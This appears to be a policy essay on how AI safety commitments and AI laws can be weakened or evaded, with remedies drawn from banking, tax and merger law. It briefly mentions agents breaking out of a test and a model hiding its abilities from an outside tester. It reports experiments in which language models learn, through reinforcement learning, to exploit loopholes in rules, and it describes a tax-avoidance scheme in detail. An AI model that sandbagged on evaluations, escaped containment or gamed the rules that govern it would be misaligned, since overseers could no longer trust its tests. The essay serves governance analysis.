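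Alder publishes few details, so Birch concludes that it lacks this evidence and releases a model that stops 85% of dangerous requests. Alder confirms that its rival is now less careful and lowers its own standard to 90%. This gives Birch even less reason to think that Alder can contain the risk, and its next model stops 75%. Alder then lowers its standard to 80%. Both companies have followed their rules throughout, but out of every 1,000 dangerous requests, 200 now get through at Alder and 250 at Birch, up from 50 at each.

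The real clauses have some limits that this example lacks. Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever anyone else does, and OpenAI's condition on overall risk should stop it from matching every cut a rival makes to its safeguards. But each company judges for itself whether the conditions hold, with limited knowledge of the other. If Alder had let an independent tester confirm its 95%, Birch would have had no excuse for the first step.

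### A separate document for the law

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which could have made Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy legally binding. Anthropic instead meets the law's requirements through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy now covers only the measures that the company considers most important for the worst dangers.

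Anthropic has good reasons to keep its own policy separate from the document it writes to comply with SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk by casualties and dollar damage, while Anthropic's policy focuses on threats to human survival or global stability. A policy written to satisfy every statute would also be longer and harder for staff to use.

But keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework probably leaves the more ambitious promises without legal force. If Anthropic skipped a Risk Report, California could not rely on the Responsible Scaling Policy alone. It would have to show that the compliance framework contained the same promise, that the voluntary policy also counted as a framework under SB 53, or that the company had misled the public. A law that enforces whatever a company has written gives the company's lawyers a reason to limit the legal document to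 what the company is sure to do.

OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while the older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on compute thresholds. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February of breaking the Preparedness Framework, the company had no separate legal document to cite. It could now reply that breaching the Preparedness Framework does not breach SB 53, though this might fail because OpenAI describes its practices as the combination of both frameworks.

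SB 53 lets a developer change its legally required framework without anyone's approval, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does forbid a company to quietly ignore a promise that is still on its website, and an employee or journalist can compare the old and new versions.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, whose existing text would determine whether it could release Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, summarised OpenAI's position that the framework no longer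 fitted the systems the company was building.

OpenAI said it made the change because it wanted one framework to bring together monitoring, alignment and security at every stage from training to release. The existing framework concentrated on what a model could do and when the company could deploy it. Stronger rules for training made sense after agents had broken out of a test.

The timing still invited suspicion, because a company that rewrites a rule just as the trigger is met can change the result in its own favour. OpenAI did not do so in this case, since on 1 September it judged Astra under the existing definition of Critical and approved its release under the existing, though vague, standard for safeguards.

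OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, explains how the company contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects against misuse after release. This covers much of what OpenAI wanted the new framework to bring together. The old text remains in place, including the promise to halt development of a Critical model, but the company has already announced that it will change that text. Neither staff who want to rely on a clause nor outsiders who would complain if OpenAI ignored it can know whether the clause will survive.

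### The pacing proposals of November 2026

On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed limits that would apply to more than one company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and measures to control the overall pace. Congress would decide the terms, and a company's board could not vote to change them. The proposal addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was not asking for enough regulation. The law's prospects are uncertain, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

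Anthropic also took some steps on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a new model every 120 days and each wait delays the next model by its full length, a 14-day wait reduces its output from about 3 models a year to 2.7, while a wait of 60 to 90 days reduces it to between 1.7 and 2. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

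Anthropic is offering to move from 14 days to 60 if its competitors must do the same, which fits its argument about collective action. Only the 14-day version is in force, and Anthropic can shorten it at any time. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the voluntary steps over time.

Amodei's essay makes another conditional commitment in passing. He opposes a general pause partly because he thinks AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition depends entirely on what Anthropic believes, so no measurement or threshold would show that it had been met. The company also has much more to lose from changing its mind than it had in 2023.

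Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, preferred an agreement between developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on each limit and need adequate safeguards before moving to the next. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has separately proposed common limits based partly on perplexity.

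A shared limit would be harder for OpenAI to loosen than its own framework, because OpenAI would need the other developers' consent or would have to leave the agreement openly. But the limits are meant to change over time, and all the developers would gain commercially from raising them. If they all found a limit inconvenient at the same time, they could agree to raise it without breaking a promise. An outside body with a veto would prevent this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures, alongside joint action by the companies, to change incentives and help with monitoring, but it leaves concrete proposals on pacing for later.

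| Commitment | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | All frontier developers it covers | Congress |
| Altman and Brockman's shared limits | Developers that agree to them | Those developers |

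## Drafting rules that are harder to evade

A company cannot amend a law, but it can look for gaps in the wording. The law's drafters have to choose between a precise rule, such as "more than 10^26 FLOP", and a broad standard, such as "a model that could cause catastrophic harm".

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules and standards differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers settle what a rule requires before people act, while courts or officials settle what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply. Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each case, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $210,000 to apply. The rule is cheaper once there are more than 20 cases. Banks apply the rule on large cash deposits constantly, so a precise rule is worth the cost of writing it. A law for a dozen AI developers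 might apply to few cases, which favours a standard, unless it has to be applied to every training run.

A precise rule also makes it easier for a company to design a product that stays just within the limit, as Nvidia did after the 2022 chip limits. The tax scholar David Weisbach argued that this makes precise rules fragile. A tax rule that gives the wrong result for one rare transaction does little harm until advisers notice and the transaction becomes common. Under a standard, a court can reject the transaction because it defeats the law's purpose. But standards also create uncertainty for people who want to comply. A developer unsure whether its model "could cause" a catastrophe may delay a harmless release.

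### When uncertainty reduces gaming

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when it helps to leave people unsure which incentive rule will apply. In their model, an employer needs a worker to do two tasks, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer publishes a fixed pay rate for each task, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. The employer can instead announce two pay formulas, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both.

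Suppose a developer has 100 days of staff time for safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds the cyber work easier. If a regulator awards half a point for each day, the developer earns 50 points however it divides the time, so it spends all 100 days on cyber. Now suppose the regulator will instead draw lots to decide which subject earns 0.9 points a day and which earns 0.1. Working only on cyber then earns either 90 points or 10, but an even split is certain to earn 50.

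The random formula does worse than a published one if the worker has no private knowledge or cares too little about risk, or if the employer has little need for balance between the tasks. It also exposes the worker to risk, which the employer has to pay for. The benefit of randomizing was clearest when the worker only slightly preferred one task. A developer that can easily afford the fine for a low score might gamble.

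This result supports unannounced tests chosen by a regulator, but not vague wording in a company's own safety framework, because the company interprets that wording itself and so faces little uncertainty about it.

### Banning avoidance

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Drug traffickers avoided the reports by splitting their cash into smaller transactions, which several appeals courts did not consider a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. In 1986 Congress made it illegal to structure a transaction "for the purpose of evading" the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets the maximum sentence at five years in prison, or ten if the person was also breaking another law.

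The U.S. Supreme Court considered the ban in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks, where he bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He admitted that he did not want anyone to report the cash.

The court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The law punished only "willful" violations, and the jury had convicted him without having to find that he knew structuring was illegal. The majority worried about a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week because she fears a tax audit. It also cited an 1862 stamp tax of two cents on cheques for $20 or more, which people could lawfully avoid by writing two cheques for $10.

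Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases. Congress responded in less than nine months by removing the word "willful" for structuring offences, so prosecutors now need to prove only that a defendant acted to evade the report.

The broader ban caught many people like the shopkeeper. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that the money was legal in 91% of the 278 investigations it examined where the source was clear. The owners included restaurants, jewellery shops and petrol stations. Investigators generally seized the money based on the pattern of deposits. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, most of which nobody appeared to have checked. The Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", which took less time than cases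 against drug traffickers.

The IRS stopped most such seizures in October 2014. A 2019 law, quoted in Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money*, now lets the IRS seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

An AI law could similarly prohibit a developer from dividing, stopping or transferring a training run "for the purpose of" staying below a threshold. With so few developers, officials could read the planning documents for each suspicious run instead of relying on a pattern of numbers. A run that stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP because the money ran out would be lawful. Cases would be difficult when the cheaper method also avoided the rule, since the developer could truthfully say it wanted to save money.

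The wording therefore has to deal with mixed motives. SEC Rule 12g5-1 applies only if circumvention was the primary purpose, and Rule 13d-3 requires a plan or scheme to evade disclosure. A ban that applied whenever avoidance was "one of the main purposes" would be easier to enforce but would expose more ordinary business decisions to investigation.

The American merger rule that disregards avoidance devices is milder. In 2016 Canon paid Toshiba about $6.1 billion for its medical-equipment business, while a company created for the deal bought the voting shares for a nominal price and held them until competition authorities had cleared the purchase. The American authorities treated this as a device to avoid notification, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million, together less than 0.1% of the price. Disregarding the device lets officials apply the ordinary rule, but it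 deters little if the worst outcome is a small penalty several years later.

### Adding up, designating and updating

An aggregation rule counts related things together, so it doesn't matter why they were divided. The suspended 50% ownership rule for American exports does this for companies on the Entity List.

California could close the gap in SB 53 for sister companies that share a training run by applying the compute threshold to a developer "together with its affiliates". But that would also cover two subsidiaries that spent 7 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP on unrelated models, even though neither model reaches the threshold on its own. A better rule would add up affiliates' compute only when it contributes to the same model or its successors.

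Some evasion will get past any formula, but the European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP can catch part of it. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, data, test results and number of users. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered businesses there have access to it. The Commission could therefore designate a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP if the student had learned dangerous abilities from a much larger teacher.

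Under Article 52, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. Designation and the right to rebut the presumption above the threshold together correct errors in both directions. But designation requires officials who can assess a model, and a small developer cannot be sure in advance that the law won't apply to it.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security can close a gap without waiting for a new rule by sending a company a letter that requires a licence for a particular product, as it did with Nvidia's H20. The letter binds only the recipient, however, and gives little warning. An AI regulator with this power could be required to publish a general rule within six months or let the letter lapse.

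A regulator can also update the threshold, but first has to decide what the threshold is for. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that improvements in algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after three years a model trained with 6.25 × 10^23 FLOP would match one that needed 10^25, so a threshold meant to catch the same abilities would have to fall by a factor of 16. The article also reports that developers' training compute grows four to five times a year. That is at least 64-fold over the same three years, so a threshold meant to select only the largest models would have to rise.

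An early draft of California's SB 1047 tried to build the adjustment into its definition of covered models. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 (Pistillo and Villalobos). That definition would have kept up with better algorithms, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied. The final bill used fixed numbers and required a state agency to update them from 2027.

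Erben and colleagues recommended regular reviews of the EU threshold and suggested that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. Early notice gives officials time to react before the model exists. But a developer can commit resources in stages, so the date of commitment is open to dispute.

### Who decides, and what the laws contain

Many of these devices depend on a decision by someone outside the regulated company. An outsider has less reason to overlook a danger but also has less information. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays is less independent, because it has a reason to please the developer. An outside body may also have to decide in a hurry, as the committee on credit default swaps did in the Windstream case.

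Three bills in Congress would give more decisions to the government, according to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None had become law by 4 December.

| Law or bill | Devices against evasion | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Cumulative compute; designation below the threshold and rebuttal above it; a threshold the Commission can amend | No provision on distillation |
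| California SB 53 | Later modifications count towards compute; affiliates' revenue counts together; yearly review of definitions | The reviewing department can only recommend changes |
| New York RAISE Act | Affiliates' revenue counts together; "persons acting in concert" count as one; owners' names go to the state; a state office can make rules | A developer first decides for itself whether it must register |
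| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills | A regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models; the MONITOR bill adds approval before release, and the SAFE AI bill adds government evaluators inside companies | Not in force |

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that frontier AI rules should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as very high annual spending on AI research and development, instead of to models above a compute threshold. Much of the danger comes from what a company does across all its models, including how it secures them and uses them internally. A company also cannot avoid such rules by distilling a model, training it in stages or moving computation from training to use. If the spending threshold were $1 billion a year, a company that spent $3 billion would be covered even if each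 of its models used less than 10^25 FLOP.

The main objection is that spending is another proxy. The rule could miss a small team that spends $2 million fine-tuning a freely available model for biological weapons work, yet cover a large company that makes only harmless translation software. Companies can also divide spending between affiliates or describe research as ordinary product development, so the rule would still need aggregation and accounting standards. Supporters can reply that a spending test only needs to identify the companies worth supervising, and that other laws can deal with small groups that misuse a model.

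A law can combine both approaches, but whom it covers then depends on whether it joins the conditions with "and" or "or". SB 53's stricter duties, like the 2022 chip limits, apply only if two conditions are met. A startup with no revenue is therefore exempt, as is a rich company whose models stay below 10^26. With "or", the duties would apply to both, along with many large companies that have no dangerous model. To limit these false triggers, a law could require only registration and basic reports from a company that meets one condition, and impose the full duties if it meets both or an official designates it.

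### The pause rule, redrafted

A stronger version of the invented company's pause rule, which depended on a 60% score on a biological-weapons test, might read as follows:

| Part | New wording | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity and threshold | The rule applies if an outside tester cannot rule out that the system would help a novice make a biological weapon; a score of 60% on unpublished questions creates a presumption that it would | The model hides its ability, or the tester tries too little |
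| Unit of count | Models that work together count as one system, and affiliates' models count as the company's | An unrelated customer combines them |
| Decider | A public body chooses the tester, and the company pays a fixed fee to that body | The tester depends on the company for access |
| Required response | Training of the system and its successors stops within 48 hours, except for safety work the tester approves, until the tester confirms that safeguards meet a standard published in advance | The company describes other research as safety work |
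| Exit or amendment | A weaker version takes effect after 12 months and never applies to a model already in training | The company breaks the promise openly |
| Avoidance | Nobody may arrange work for the purpose of staying outside the rule | The company has a plausible business reason |

The company could no longer evade the commitment by splitting a capability between a chemistry model and a biology model, because the tester would examine the combined product. If the product scored 66%, the company would have to stop unless it could rebut the presumption. If the score was high because the questions had leaked, the tester could repeat the test with new questions and end the pause within days.

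The remaining risk is considerable. If the tester catches a dangerous system 90% of the time and the company builds five of them, the chance of catching all five is 59% (0.9^5), assuming the tests are independent. Nobody can enforce the rule if it exists only on the company's website. The company would have to put it in a contract with someone willing to sue, or a legislature would have to put it in a statute. Neither would stop a rival company that had made no such promise.

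### Can AI find loopholes faster than lawmakers close them?

In 2026 some commentators argued that AI models would soon find loopholes so quickly and cheaply that legislatures and courts could not keep up. The main evidence is an experiment that Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated environments, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities or companies had since closed. They removed the fixes and gave the old rules to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small model with freely available weights.

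The model received the rules and a scoring formula, and wrote plans to earn a high score. A second AI model simulated what each plan would achieve, and reinforcement learning rewarded the better plans. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. When a plan exploited one, the system added a patch prohibiting that exploit, and training continued.

The trained model found loopholes corresponding to 61% of the historical fixes. In an environment about air fares, for example, one plan matched nine of the ten fixes. It included "hidden-city" ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheap ticket with a connection and gets off at the connecting airport. In an environment about drug patents, the model's early discoveries corresponded to reforms from 2003 and 2013, in that order, and later ones to bills that Congress has not passed.

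Despite the headline figure, the experiment is better evidence that models can already find many loopholes than that training makes them much better at it. With the same number of attempts, the untrained model found 54% of the historical loopholes, though it may have remembered some of them because they were publicly documented. In 20 environments set in invented worlds, where memory would help less, the untrained model found 61% of the planted loopholes and the trained one found 52%.

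When Liu and colleagues ran five environments for 100 rounds instead of ten, scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding new loopholes despite the patches. Often it adapted the same basic trick to the wording of the latest patch. Raising the simulated penalties twentyfold delayed the first discovery but had little effect on the total. However, an AI model wrote the patches, and many banned a visible detail of the trick but not the trick itself. The environments also had no court that could reject a plan because it defeated the law's purpose. The experiment shows the weakness of narrow rules patched one at a time, but it did not test broad standards or a power of designation.

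A loophole that works in a simulation may also fail in law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave two models from 2024 the relevant law, facts and goals for 36 known American tax-avoidance schemes and asked for a strategy for each. A tax expert judged that 11 of the strategies from OpenAI's o1-preview and seven from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 would work.

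One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. A taxpayer and several other investors hold a fund that makes two opposite bets, so one loses what the other gains. The fund sells the losing bet while the taxpayer owns most of the fund. The other investors then add money, which reduces the taxpayer's share, and only then does the fund sell the winning bet. If each bet is worth $1 million and the taxpayer's share falls from 90% to 10%, the taxpayer reports a loss of $900,000 and a gain of $100,000, although the fund as a whole has lost nothing.

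Newer models were still poor at identifying schemes that would fail. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues altered each of the 36 schemes so that it could not work, Claude 4 still rated 20 of them viable and o3 rated 12 viable. A company relying on such advice would need a lawyer to check it, which would slow the search for workable schemes. But all these models are at least a year and a half old and much weaker than today's, so the results probably understate what a company could do now.

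Another approach is to translate the law into formal rules that a computer can search systematically. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) used a prototype of this kind to expose a tax loophole. They found that the translation was the main bottleneck, because even larger language models did not do it well enough.

Lawmakers were slow to close loopholes long before AI could help anyone find them. If AI had found Nvidia's way around the 2022 chip export limits on the first day, the loophole would have stayed open for 12 months instead of about 11. AI's larger effect is to make searching for loopholes cheap enough for many more companies, including those that could never afford a specialist lawyer.

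Governments can use the same tools before a rule takes effect, as Liu and colleagues suggest, with human experts checking the results. Suppose a draft has ten loopholes and the government's search finds six. If a company's search has a 60% chance of finding each of the other four, it will find at least one 97% of the time (1 − 0.4^4). That calculation assumes the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same loopholes, and the government will already have closed most of them. But AI developers can use their newest models before anyone else can, and they know their own operations better than any official does. To test a draft AI law properly, a government would need early access to those models too.
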